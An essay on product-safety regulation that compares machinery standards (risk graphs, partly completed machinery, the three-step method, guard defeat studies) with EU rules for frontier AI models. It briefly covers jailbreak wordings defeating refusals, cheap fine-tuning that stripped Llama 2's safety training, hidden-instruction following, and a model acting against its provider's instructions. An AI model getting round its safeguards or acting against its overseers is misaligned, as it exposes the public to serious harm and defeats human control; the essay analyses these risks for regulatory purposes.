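There are two reasons to hold providers of frontier models responsible for criminal misuse, even if saw makers are not responsible for what criminals do with saws. First, a frontier model may give an attacker help that would be hard to get elsewhere, while one saw is much like another. Second, a provider that runs a model on its own servers can see requests and refuse them, which a saw maker cannot do. If the provider publishes the model's weights, the second reason no longer applies and the first becomes more pressing. The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable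 misuse also has no exception for illegal acts, although it applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and not to models as such.

### The argument of Pouget and Zuhdi

In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) make the best-known argument that this method does not work for general-purpose models. Hadrien Pouget worked on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Ranj Zuhdi is a software quality consultant with a background in medical technology.

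Pouget and Zuhdi argue that risk management standards assume a specific intended use and its foreseeable misuse, and rely on both to decide which risks matter and what to do about them. General-purpose models have either no intended purpose or a very general one. GPT-4, they write, was made just to predict the next word of a text, yet people use it for a wide range of tasks. An assessor could evaluate a system that gives medical advice on particular conditions, but the same system would have to meet different requirements if an employer used it to run job interviews. Anyone who assesses the model itself would have to anticipate all such uses. In practice, people fall back on generic risks such as hate speech or the leaking of personal data. Pouget and Zuhdi doubt that such general concerns can become reliable and verifiable practice, and they expect much of the work to fall on downstream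 developers, the companies that build applications on a model.

They support this with the example of medical devices. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based devices received the CE mark in Europe, more than half of them for radiology, although no standards covered AI in medicine. Regulators could accept them because most did one narrow task and were trained on a well-defined set of data, neither of which is true of a general-purpose model.

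Under ISO's definition, the provider of a general-purpose model does state an intended use when it publishes a policy on what customers may do. Even a manual that gave "any lawful purpose" as the intended use would satisfy the definition. But a designer could not derive from that phrase the list of tasks or the description of users that the later steps need. The main problem is therefore that the intended use of a general-purpose model places almost no limits on how it is used.

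A better objection is that people also use electric drills and personal computers for countless purposes, and both have safety standards. But a drill always turns a bit, and its hazards come from the turning, so they stay much the same whether the user is putting up a shelf or building a boat. The computer is a closer comparison. European product law covers the danger that it will give its owner an electric shock or catch fire, and electrical safety standards don't cover what the owner does with the software. Standards writers dealt with a product of unlimited uses by covering the dangers that are present whatever the use.

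The Code of Practice of 2025 does something similar for the most capable models. Its signatories must always assess the same four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence. The list is based on outcomes that would be intolerable whatever the model was for, rather than on a statement of intended use. Providers write the risk scenarios themselves, whereas a machine designer would take them from the machine's tasks. This answers part of Pouget and Zuhdi's objection, because an assessor now has specific risks to look for, whichever companies later build on the model.

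For ordinary uses, the objection is as strong as it was in 2024. The Code's list does not include a wrong dose in a medical answer or an unfair score in a job interview. The standards that JTC 21 is drafting for high-risk systems do not apply to the model, and they do not cover the many applications that the Act does not class as high-risk.

### What could a type-C standard attach to?

Machinery standards come in three types, which differ mostly in how much each committee knows about the product. Type-A standards set out concepts and principles for all machinery, and ISO 12100 is the main one. Type-B standards deal with a single safety aspect or safeguard across many kinds of machine. ISO 13857, for example, gives the distances that keep arms and legs out of reach of a danger, whether a saw blade or a press. Type-C standards deal with one kind of machine in detail. ISO 20500-2, which ISO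 (2026) published in February, has all the features of a type-C standard. It covers road-milling machines, which strip worn asphalt from a road, and addresses their significant hazards over their whole life, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

A type-C standard takes precedence where it departs from the other two types. Its committee has looked at a real machine, with known tasks and operators, and has in effect fixed the limits once for every manufacturer. This is hard to do for a product with no particular task.

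A standard for a single application would be easier to write, but it would not cover the underlying model. Software that ranks CVs, for example, has a task, a setting and a known group of people it can harm, so a committee could write a standard for it almost as a machinery committee would. The model underneath may also be used to answer questions about viruses.

A committee could instead write one standard for each danger, such as help with biological weapons, and apply it to all frontier models. In machinery terms, each would be a type-B standard, which covers one safety aspect across many products. The Code's four risks would convert easily into such standards. They could specify how to test for a danger but, like a table of safe distances, would not specify what a particular product needs.

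The nearest thing to a type-C standard would probably attach to the way a provider releases a model. A chatbot that can only write text to its user is one kind of product. An agent that can operate the user's accounts is another, and a set of weights that anyone can download is a third. Each has limits that the provider knows or can set:

| Limit | For a machine | For a released model |
|---|---|---|
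| Use | Operators, their training, other people nearby | Who can get access, what checks they pass, which requests the provider blocks |
| Space | Range of movement, room for people | Tools, accounts and networks that the model can reach |
| Time | Service life, maintenance intervals | How long the provider keeps the version available, and whether it can withdraw it |

The Machinery Regulation already has a rule of this sort for machines that learn. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The provider of an agent may be unable to define its task but can still limit where it acts. A provider that publishes a model's weights, however, can set almost none of the limits in the table.

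Providers invent new ways of releasing models faster than committees write standards. Pouget and Zuhdi write that a standard usually takes about three years to develop and often more than five to update, and they suggest technical reports as a quicker option. It would make sense to put the tests for each danger in standards that can last, and the details of each kind of release in shorter documents that a committee can replace often.

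### Partly completed machinery

Machinery law has long dealt with products that have no specific use yet. The regulation defines partly completed machinery as an assembly that "cannot in itself perform a specific application" and that is meant only to be built into other machinery. A typical example is a robot arm without a gripper or a program, which could later be used to weld cars or pack biscuits.

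Whether a machine is complete therefore depends more on its application than on missing parts. Under the regulation, an assembly that lacks only the upload of software for an application the manufacturer has foreseen already counts as a complete machine. The robot arm has all its own parts but is still incomplete, because its maker does not know what it will do. By this test, a general-purpose model offered to developers is an incomplete product.

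The maker of the arm must still carry out a risk assessment and meet every relevant essential requirement, apart from those that can only be met when someone builds the arm into a machine. It then supplies two documents in place of the usual declaration of conformity. The declaration of incorporation lists the requirements the maker has applied and fulfilled, and states that nobody may put the arm into service until the final machine has been declared in conformity. The assembly instructions describe the conditions for safely building the arm into a machine and warn about misuses that experience has shown might occur. They must also clearly identify the version of the arm they apply to.

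The AI Act has a rough equivalent. Article 53 requires documentation that lets downstream developers understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. An annex sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the model's input and output formats, the technical means of integration and information about the training data. Signatories of the Code also undertake to answer a developer's request for such information, normally within 14 days.

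Much of this corresponds to the assembly instructions, but none of it corresponds to the declaration of incorporation. A developer who builds a patient helpline on a model is not told which safety requirements the provider has already met, and so cannot tell which ones remain. Providers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluations and the results for the authorities, but the minimum information they must give developers does not include them. The ban on early use also has only a partial counterpart, since only high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market.

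In 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi recommended standard transparency requirements for models, along with guidelines to help developers evaluate them. They pointed to IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, which requires a manufacturer to assess any off-the-shelf software it uses. If the supplier's documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and testing. This is sensible for a medical company with a testing department but would be much harder for a small firm that rents access to a model. That is a good reason for a future standard to require something like a declaration of incorporation.

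### The robot maker and the integrator

Industrial robots show how the division of duties works when both sides have a detailed standard. The first part of ISO 10218 is for the maker of the robot. The second is largely for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, a workpiece and safeguards to make a working installation. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the new edition absorbed guidance on grippers and manual loading that ISO had published separately. It also took in the requirements for collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a space, and added cybersecurity requirements.

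In ELE Times, a member of the committee that revised the standard advises against the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, because only an application can be collaborative. Any robot can work beside people with the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner that detects them. But even an arm with weak motors can do serious harm if the integrator fits it with a knife. The same caution seems right for the ordinary uses of a general-purpose model. A provider that advertises a "safe model" has not shown that a helpline built on it is safe for patients.

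The duties fit together because the maker hands over figures that the integrator can use. Robot makers measure how long a robot takes to stop. Suppose an integrator wants to protect it with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when somebody walks through. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives the necessary distance roughly as

distance = approach speed × total stopping time + an allowance for reach.

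The standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the curtain and the robot together need half a second to stop the movement, the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres plus the allowance from the danger. The calculation doesn't require the maker to know what the robot will be doing or the integrator to know how the brakes work.

A model provider could also publish figures, such as how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document during a test. But this rate depends on the developer's instructions to the model, the tools it can use and the documents it reads. Pouget and Zuhdi note that these models can give very different outputs for seemingly similar inputs. The helpline's developer would therefore have to repeat the test on the helpline itself, and use the provider's figure only to decide what to test most thoroughly. The provider may also replace the model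 without changing its name, whereas a robot keeps the brakes it was delivered with. A standard could at least require providers to identify each version and warn developers before a change, so that developers know when to test again.

### Dangers that belong to the model

Both machinery precedents rest on the assumption that most of the danger arises when somebody builds the part into something larger. A robot arm that has not been installed can hardly hurt anyone. A frontier model can help a person make a weapon through the provider's own chat service, with no integrator involved. It can also cause harm while only the provider's staff are using it, if it acts against their instructions, and a thief can steal its weights before release. A criminal who builds on the model is also an integrator, and will ignore the warnings in the assembly instructions.

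The comparison with partly completed machinery still partly holds, because its maker also has to deal with some dangers alone. An arm with faulty wiring can electrocute a fitter before it has any application, and the law does not allow its maker to leave the wiring to the integrator. The integrator takes over only the requirements that nobody can fulfil earlier. This rule would work well for models. A provider can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and reduce that help, before any developer is involved, so the duty should rest with the provider. Whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's instructions, so much of that duty has to wait for the developer. Manipulation would need duties on both sides, since the risk depends on both the model's ability to persuade and the application's audience.

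A robot's integrator chooses the tool, the layout and the safeguards, and so controls most of the serious risks, whereas the provider of a frontier model controls most of its worst risks. A standard that copied ISO 10218's division of responsibility too closely could let providers pass on dangers that no downstream developer can control.

Developers can also undo what the provider has done. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a different test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies another's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing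 power used to train the original.

That threshold measures effort, and removing a safeguard can take very little. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than 200 dollars. A rule based on machinery practice would depend on whether the change made the model more dangerous, whatever it cost. It would also require the original provider to treat cheap removal as foreseeable and to test for it before publishing the weights.

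## Estimating risk and deciding when it is low enough

After defining a machine's limits and listing its hazards, the designer must judge how large each risk is and whether it is already low enough. Machinery standards provide a method for estimating risk and, for some safety devices, a numerical limit on how often they may fail. Providers of frontier models must make the same judgements with much less guidance.

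### The four elements of risk

ISO 12100 divides risk into four elements. The first is severity, which depends on how bad an injury would be and whether one event could hurt several people. The other three determine how probable the harm is: people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

ISO's 2025 draft lists what designers can consider under each element. Exposure depends on how often people enter the danger zone, how long they stay and why they need to go there. For the hazardous event, designers can use reliability data, accident records and comparisons with similar machines. Avoidance depends partly on how quickly the danger develops. A slow conveyor may crush as hard as a fast press, but a worker has more time to pull a hand out. Avoidance also depends on whether the person has the training to recognise the danger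 and the room to escape.

Some rules guard against underestimating risk. The designer must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is improbable. In the 2010 edition, ISO assumes that any hazard will eventually cause harm unless someone takes protective measures. It also warns designers not to treat a clean accident record as a sign of low risk.

ISO 12100 contains no scale for combining the elements of risk. IDEC's *ISO12100*, a guide from a company that makes safety switches, describes several methods, such as adding up scores, reading a level from a matrix or following a graph. IDEC also notes that the standard sets no tolerable level of risk, and says it is important for companies to define one before they start. The estimate is often only qualitative, because many designers lack the data or resources for anything more precise.

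### A hand-fed press on the risk graph

ISO 13849-1 is more exact, but it covers only the safety-related parts of control systems, such as the light curtain, electronics and valves that stop a press when somebody reaches in. For each safety function, the designer uses a risk graph to find a required performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the graph in a guide to the 2015 edition. It involves three choices:

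- **Severity:** S1 for slight, normally reversible injury, or S2 for death or normally irreversible injury.
- **Exposure:** F1 if it is rare or short, or F2 if it is frequent or long.
- **Avoidance:** P1 if it is possible under specific conditions, or P2 if it is scarcely possible.

On a hand-fed power press, the likely injury is a crushed hand, which is normally irreversible, so severity is S2. The operator reaches in on every cycle, far more often than once every 15 minutes, the rate above which the standard recommends F2. The ram comes down too fast for the operator to pull back, so avoidance is P2. The worst score on all three leads to performance level e.

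The committee for mechanical presses arrived at the same level. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2023), which adopts ISO's press standard unchanged, requires level e for the function that stops the ram when a hand breaks the light curtain. Other functions on the same press need a lower level, such as d for stopping the devices that eject finished pieces.

Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that could stop the safety function from working when it is needed.

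| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures for one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

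Level e therefore allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which would take one press about 1,140 years of running day and night. If 5,000 presses each work 2,000 hours a year, the limit allows fewer than one dangerous failure a year among them. Such a failure injures someone only if a hand is under the ram when it comes down.

Checking this figure by observation could take a thousand years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components, which they find in manufacturers' data sheets and databases. They also take account of duplicate channels and of how well the system detects its own faults. Duplication helps little if one event, such as contamination or overheating, disables both channels, so a duplicated system must also score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures against such common causes.

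The graph largely leaves out the fourth element, the chance of a hazardous event. If that chance is low, for example because comparable machines have few accidents, the designer may reduce the required level by one step. But IFA warns that the reduced level must not be lower than the level on those machines, because their good record does not show that weaker safeguards would have been enough.

### Random and systematic failures

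The ten-million-hour figure covers only random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but the rate among thousands of valves is fairly steady. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the design, such as an undersized part or an error in the control logic. Every unit built to that design has the same mistake and fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

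Software does not wear out, so it has only systematic failures. A program that mishandles a certain combination of inputs has done so since delivery, on every machine that runs it. In the 2010 edition, ISO defines failure as the end of an item's ability to do its job and notes that this concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. A bug may look random to an operator because the triggering inputs occur at irregular times, but no database lists a failure rate for it.

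ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for how people specify, write and test safety-related software, and these become stricter as the performance level rises. A manufacturer therefore cannot claim level e from the calculated figure alone.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has studied what actually goes wrong with control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is the second edition of a booklet from 1995, with the same analysis of incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade article, gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents:

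| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In the largest group of failures, the people who specified the system had asked for the wrong thing or left something out. About three-fifths of all the failures were present before the system went into operation. The sample is small and old, and HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness through case studies, so these proportions may not hold for control systems in general. Even so, a calculation based on component wear would probably have predicted few of these incidents.

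### The same estimate for a frontier model

Suppose someone used the risk graph for a frontier model that might help a novice build a biological weapon. Severity is S2, a category that includes both one crushed hand and a million deaths. The victims of an outbreak can do little to avoid it, so avoidance is P2. Exposure is harder to score because the victims never go near the model, but people send it requests around the clock, which suggests F2. The result is again level e.

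It is unclear, though, what would count as an hour for a model. A press makes one stroke at a time, while a model holds many conversations at once. If a popular service handled 100 million hours of conversation a day, level e would allow almost ten dangerous answers a day, or more than 3,000 a year. The same limit keeps 5,000 presses below one failure a year in total.

There is also no failure rate to put into the calculation. Because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, evaluators can measure how often it gives dangerous help on a fixed set of requests. But attackers look for requests outside that set. Once one of them publishes a wording that works, the failure rate can jump from almost zero to nearly 100 percent for people who use that wording.

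More testing would not solve this. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent attempts can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below one in ten million would take 30 million attempts without a failure, all of them representative of what attackers will try.

A press designer also knows roughly who the operators are and how often they reach in. Nobody knows how many people would try to make a biological weapon if a model made it easier, and past attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate. That number could change whenever the provider cuts the price, adds a tool or publishes the weights. Some of these people might have succeeded without the model, so the estimate has to include only the risk the model adds.

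Finally, the figure for a fleet of presses assumes that their components fail independently. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that defeats one copy's refusals will usually work on the others. A million conversations without an incident are therefore weaker evidence than a million hours of press operation, because every copy may share a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Capability thresholds and safety margins

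Frontier companies mostly work around the missing failure rate by assessing what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company commits to stronger protection. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

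Measuring a model's capabilities is like measuring the force of a press's ram. Force matters a great deal, but the risk also depends on who reaches under the ram and how often. A company that chooses a capability threshold makes assumptions, written or not, about how many attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed.

Two AI companies have chosen the more cautious option when they were unsure how dangerous a model was. In one trial for Anthropic's May 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had judged that a fivefold increase would indicate significant additional risk. Although the increase was smaller than that, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold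 for stricter protections, so it applied them. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence.

Writing a plan for making a pathogen is much easier than making one. In February 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of the same data suggested that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the estimate had a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to the risk from current ones.

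### The steps in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice makes such assessments part of a procedure. For each systemic risk, a signatory gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research literature and incident data. It then evaluates the model, analyses how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The signatory must keep collecting evidence after release. The estimate can be a number, a cell in a matrix or a word such as "moderate".

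The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with risk tiers. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also justify why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable.

It must also include a safety margin for what the assessment may have missed. The model's abilities may improve after the tests, the testers may not have brought out everything it can do, and users may get round the safeguards. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold or restrict the model, or add mitigations, and then assess it again.

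Signatories can do less work on a model that is similar in safety to one they have already assessed. ISO's 2025 draft also lets designers compare a machine with a similar one, but only if the similar machine complies with its type-C standard. No such standard exists for models, so the comparison depends on the company's own earlier assessment.

### Recent attempts to put numbers on the risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities that capability thresholds leave out. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if a model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030,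 but testing showed that one had already done so in 2025.

In 2025, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, used capability tests to estimate expected deaths. Righetti estimated that models able to give novices substantial help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from about 0.15 percent to 1 percent, which would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That average is very uncertain, and the estimate of expected deaths changes in proportion to it.

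For cyber attacks, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine risk models in December 2025. They divided each type of attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They ran simulations to combine these estimates and linked the results to AI models' scores on hacking tests. This is the closest that AI risk assessment has come to a calculation like the one for a press. Such a calculation is more credible for hacking than for biological weapons, because criminals attack computer systems every day and investigators can count the losses.

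### Who sets the acceptable level

In the 2025 draft, ISO defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", with legal requirements as the minimum. According to a note, this is usually the point at which further feasible measures would no longer reduce the risk significantly. In practice, several bodies share the decision. Legislators set the general duties, the type-C committee fixes the performance level of each safety function, and the manufacturer decides whatever the standard leaves open.

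Some public authorities have set numerical limits on risk. In 2001 HSE suggested a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the limit of what is tolerable for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk in the interest of society. Aviation regulators require that a failure that would destroy an airliner occur less often than about once per billion flight hours.

For frontier models, the provider defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge the result but has not published its own level of acceptable risk. AI companies have no common minimum like the one in the press standard. A press maker also profits from selling its presses, but it cannot undercut a competitor by choosing level c for the light curtain if it wants the benefit of the standard.

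ISO notes in the 2010 edition that an acceptable machine design may stop being justifiable once technical progress makes an equivalent machine with lower risk possible, which puts pressure on manufacturers to improve. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Should a standard set a number?

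The main argument for numerical thresholds is that phrases such as "meaningful help" are open to interpretation. Two companies may use the same phrase for very different risks, and one company may interpret it more leniently when a competitor is about to release a model. Any company that releases a capable model accepts some probability of disaster, whether or not it states one. If it had to state a number, others could challenge it.

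The objection that such a number would give false precision is serious. Righetti's estimate and the experts' percentages depend heavily on judgement, and most of the experts were wrong about how soon models would reach the ability they were asked about. A provider that had to stay below 0.1 percent could probably find defensible assumptions that gave an estimate of 0.09 percent. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed as a compromise that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but not yet rely on the risk thresholds to make decisions. This seems right for biological weapons, where the estimates are weakest.

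Another objection is that a standards body has no authority to decide how many deaths Europe should tolerate, since the New Approach left the level of safety to politicians. One could reply that the press committee set a number and nobody accuses it of taking over parliament's role. But that number limited how often a safety function may fail. The committee did not have to decide how many crushed hands are acceptable, and it could draw on decades of experience with presses.

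A committee for frontier models could set the same kind of limit. For biological weapons, for example, it could cap the share of untrained testers who get working help from the model within a fixed number of hours. The Commission could state in its standardisation request how much protection the limit should provide, so that a public authority would still make the political choice. Providers would still estimate the probability of an attack, but they would give a range and state their assumptions so that the AI Office could compare companies' estimates.

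## Design, guard, inform: the three-step method in machinery

When an assessment shows that a machine is still too dangerous, the designer has to reduce the risk in the order set by ISO 12100. The designer first changes the machine, then guards whatever is still dangerous, and only then warns people about any remaining danger. Machine builders call this the three-step method.

### The three steps

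The first step is inherently safe design. In the 2025 draft, ISO defines it as eliminating hazards or reducing their risks by changing the machine's design or operating characteristics "without the use of guards or protective devices". It is the only step that can remove a hazard altogether. If two moving parts could crush a hand, the designer can keep them at least 100 millimetres apart so that a hand fits safely between them, or so close together that a finger cannot enter. A weaker motor may close the parts too gently to injure anyone. Replacing a compressed-air drive with an electric one can reduce noise.

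The second step, safeguarding, deals with hazards that the designer cannot reasonably eliminate and risks that design alone cannot reduce enough. A safeguard is either a guard, meaning a physical barrier, or a protective device. Screws or welds hold a fixed guard in place, so nobody can remove it without a tool. An interlocking guard is typically a door with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens it. Protective devices include light curtains and two-hand controls. A two-hand control keeps a machine running only while the operator presses a button with each hand, so it protects the operator but not a colleague standing at the side.

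The third step is information for use, which includes signals, markings and the instruction handbook. It covers the risks that remain, the training people need and any protective equipment they should wear. ISO does not allow signs that read only "Danger", and it cautions that too many lights and sirens can lead people to disable them. Information must not replace a design change or safeguard that the designer could have used.

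After each step, the designer judges again whether the risk is low enough and checks whether the measure has created a new hazard. The designer adds any new hazard to the list and takes it through the same steps.

### A press taken through the steps

Suppose a company is designing a power press that bends steel into brackets. In the first version, the operator places each piece under the ram by hand, as on the press that needed the highest performance level.

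The simplest design change would be to limit the ram's opening to 6 millimetres or less, which is usually too small for a finger. But these brackets are 40 millimetres deep, so the ram has to travel further, and it has to be strong enough to bend steel, so the designer cannot remove the crushing hazard. Instead, the designer removes the operator's reason for reaching in by adding a feeder that pulls steel strip from a coil and ejects the finished brackets. ISO counts this as inherently safe design because it limits people's exposure to the hazard.

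The designer now repeats the assessment. An accident would be as serious as before, but nobody reaches under the ram in normal production. Fitters still do when they change the die, as do operators when the strip jams. The feeder has also added hazards, because its rollers can draw in a finger or trap a hand against the frame. The designer goes back to step one for these and widens the gap between rollers and frame. The rollers must grip the strip to pull it, so they can still draw in a finger.

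In step two, the designer closes off the sides and back of the die with a fixed guard, leaving a slot just large enough for the strip. The front gets an interlocking gate, which stops the ram when it opens, because fitters change the die several times a week and people tend to leave off a guard they have to unscrew that often. The enclosure also muffles some of the noise.

The next assessment reveals another new hazard. The feeder could shear a finger against the edge of the fixed guard. ISO's draft describes almost exactly this case and suggests a trip device, which stops the machine when it detects a person. The guard also hides the die. A fitter aligning a new die has to watch the ram come down, and if the press runs only with the gate closed, somebody will eventually tape over the switch. So the designer adds a window and a setting mode in which the ram creeps down with the gate open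 for as long as the fitter holds a button.

Step three deals with the risks that remain. The strip has sharp edges, the press is still loud enough to damage hearing, and a raised ram could drop while a fitter's arms are underneath. The handbook can require gloves, ear protection and a steel block to prop up the ram, but the designer should first ask whether an earlier step could make any of these instructions unnecessary. The designer can't change the edges of steel that arrives on a coil from another company. But a bolt that slides under the ram whenever the gate opens would do the block's job without anyone having to remember it, so this risk belongs in step two.

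### Where the emergency stop belongs

The emergency stop button does not fit neatly into any of the three steps. It does not change the hazard or keep anyone away from it, and it helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. The ram of a power press comes down in a fraction of a second, so a worker can rarely press the button soon enough to stop the first stroke, though doing so may prevent a second.

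ISO calls emergency stops complementary measures. *3-step Method*, a guide from the safety-sensor maker Keyence, explains that the 2010 edition places these measures in step two alongside safeguarding. They also include switches that cut off all power, ways of releasing stored energy, and provisions for freeing a trapped person. Under the Machinery Directive, an emergency stop must back up other safeguards and may not replace them, so a designer who has fitted one must still do the safeguarding in step two.

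### The order in law and in successive standards

Legislators wrote the order of the three steps into the first Machinery Directive in 1989. Under section 1.1.2 of the essential requirements, manufacturers must apply three principles "in the order given". They must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design, take protective measures against the risks they cannot eliminate, and inform users of the remaining risks. The Machinery Regulation keeps this order, which binds even manufacturers who don't use ISO 12100. Another 1989 directive gives employers a similar list for managing their workplaces, which begins with avoiding risks and ends with instructions to workers.

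CEN turned the principle into a detailed method in EN 292, published in 1991. ISO issued a corresponding technical report in 1992 and replaced it in 2003 with ISO 12100, a full international standard in two parts. In 2010 ISO merged the two parts with a separate standard on risk assessment.

The current revision keeps the three steps and their order. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, describes the third draft as essentially editorial. ISO has added definitions of complementary measures and tolerable risk, replaced the term "protective measures" with "risk reduction measures", and added passages on hygiene, remote control and software updates.

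In 2003, ISO dealt with control systems in its chapter on inherently safe design, but the revision moves them to the chapter on safeguarding. This may be more than an editorial change, because a speed limit that depends on the control system would then count as a safeguard. A motor too weak to exceed that speed would still be inherently safe design. The move seems right, because a control system can fail in ways that a weak motor cannot.

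The most contested change concerns when a designer may stop reducing risk. ISO's members voted down a first draft in early 2025 and a second at the end of that year. The French labour ministry's main remaining objection, set out in *ISO 12100 Revision, Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026), is to a new flowchart that lets a designer who finds a risk tolerable leave the process without going through the steps. The ministry expects some manufacturers to take this as permission to accept risks they could have reduced.

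The objection has some force, since the law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, even when they are already tolerable. ISO's draft text sets the aim as "the greatest practicable risk reduction", which is closer to the law than the flowchart is. ISO had already strengthened the definition after the first vote by adding legal requirements as the minimum. According to IBF Solutions, the flowchart is unchanged in the third draft of summer 2026. The French ministry had said it would vote against the new draft unless the text made progress.

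The ministry had more success with its other point, the guarding of belts, gears and shafts that transmit power. The second draft allowed protective devices and other methods where guards were impractical, while the law allows only fixed guards or interlocking movable ones. The third draft, like the law, allows only those two types of guard.

### The reason for the order

ISO's reason for putting design first is that measures built into the machine itself "are likely to remain effective", whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated and people may not follow instructions. The 2003 edition already gave this reason in nearly the same words. ISO appeals to experience but cites no study. Researchers have tested the claims about safeguards and instructions much more than the claim about design.

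### How often people defeat safeguards

The best-known evidence on safeguards is a study by Germany's statutory accident insurers, reported in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The insurers had noticed that workers were deliberately disabling guards but did not know how often or why. In the first part of the study, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or company safety specialists, estimated how common the practice was in metalworking. In the second, inspectors recorded 202 cases by filling in a detailed form whenever they found a disabled safeguard on their rounds, and they often questioned the operator.

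On average, respondents to the first part estimated that about 37 percent of protective devices were out of action at least some of the time, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, 2006). These are the opinions of experienced people, and nobody counted the devices. The 202 cases don't give a rate either, because inspectors recorded only machines on which they had found a defeated safeguard.

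According to the full report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, defeating a safeguard in these cases took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases did not require much effort, such as having to make or buy a special tool. The machines were not especially old. More than half dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark. Operators most often mentioned faster work and a better view of what the machine was doing as their reasons. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on average, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2.

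Of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or setup, 30 to 40 percent offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the safeguard. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article from the German insurers, attributes most tampering to a machine's protective concept, meaning that the safeguards do not suit the way people have to work.

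This weakens the study's support for ISO's claim that even well-designed safeguards can be defeated, because many of the safeguards in the German cases were badly designed. The study is good evidence that people defeat guards that get in their way, but much weaker evidence about guards that don't.

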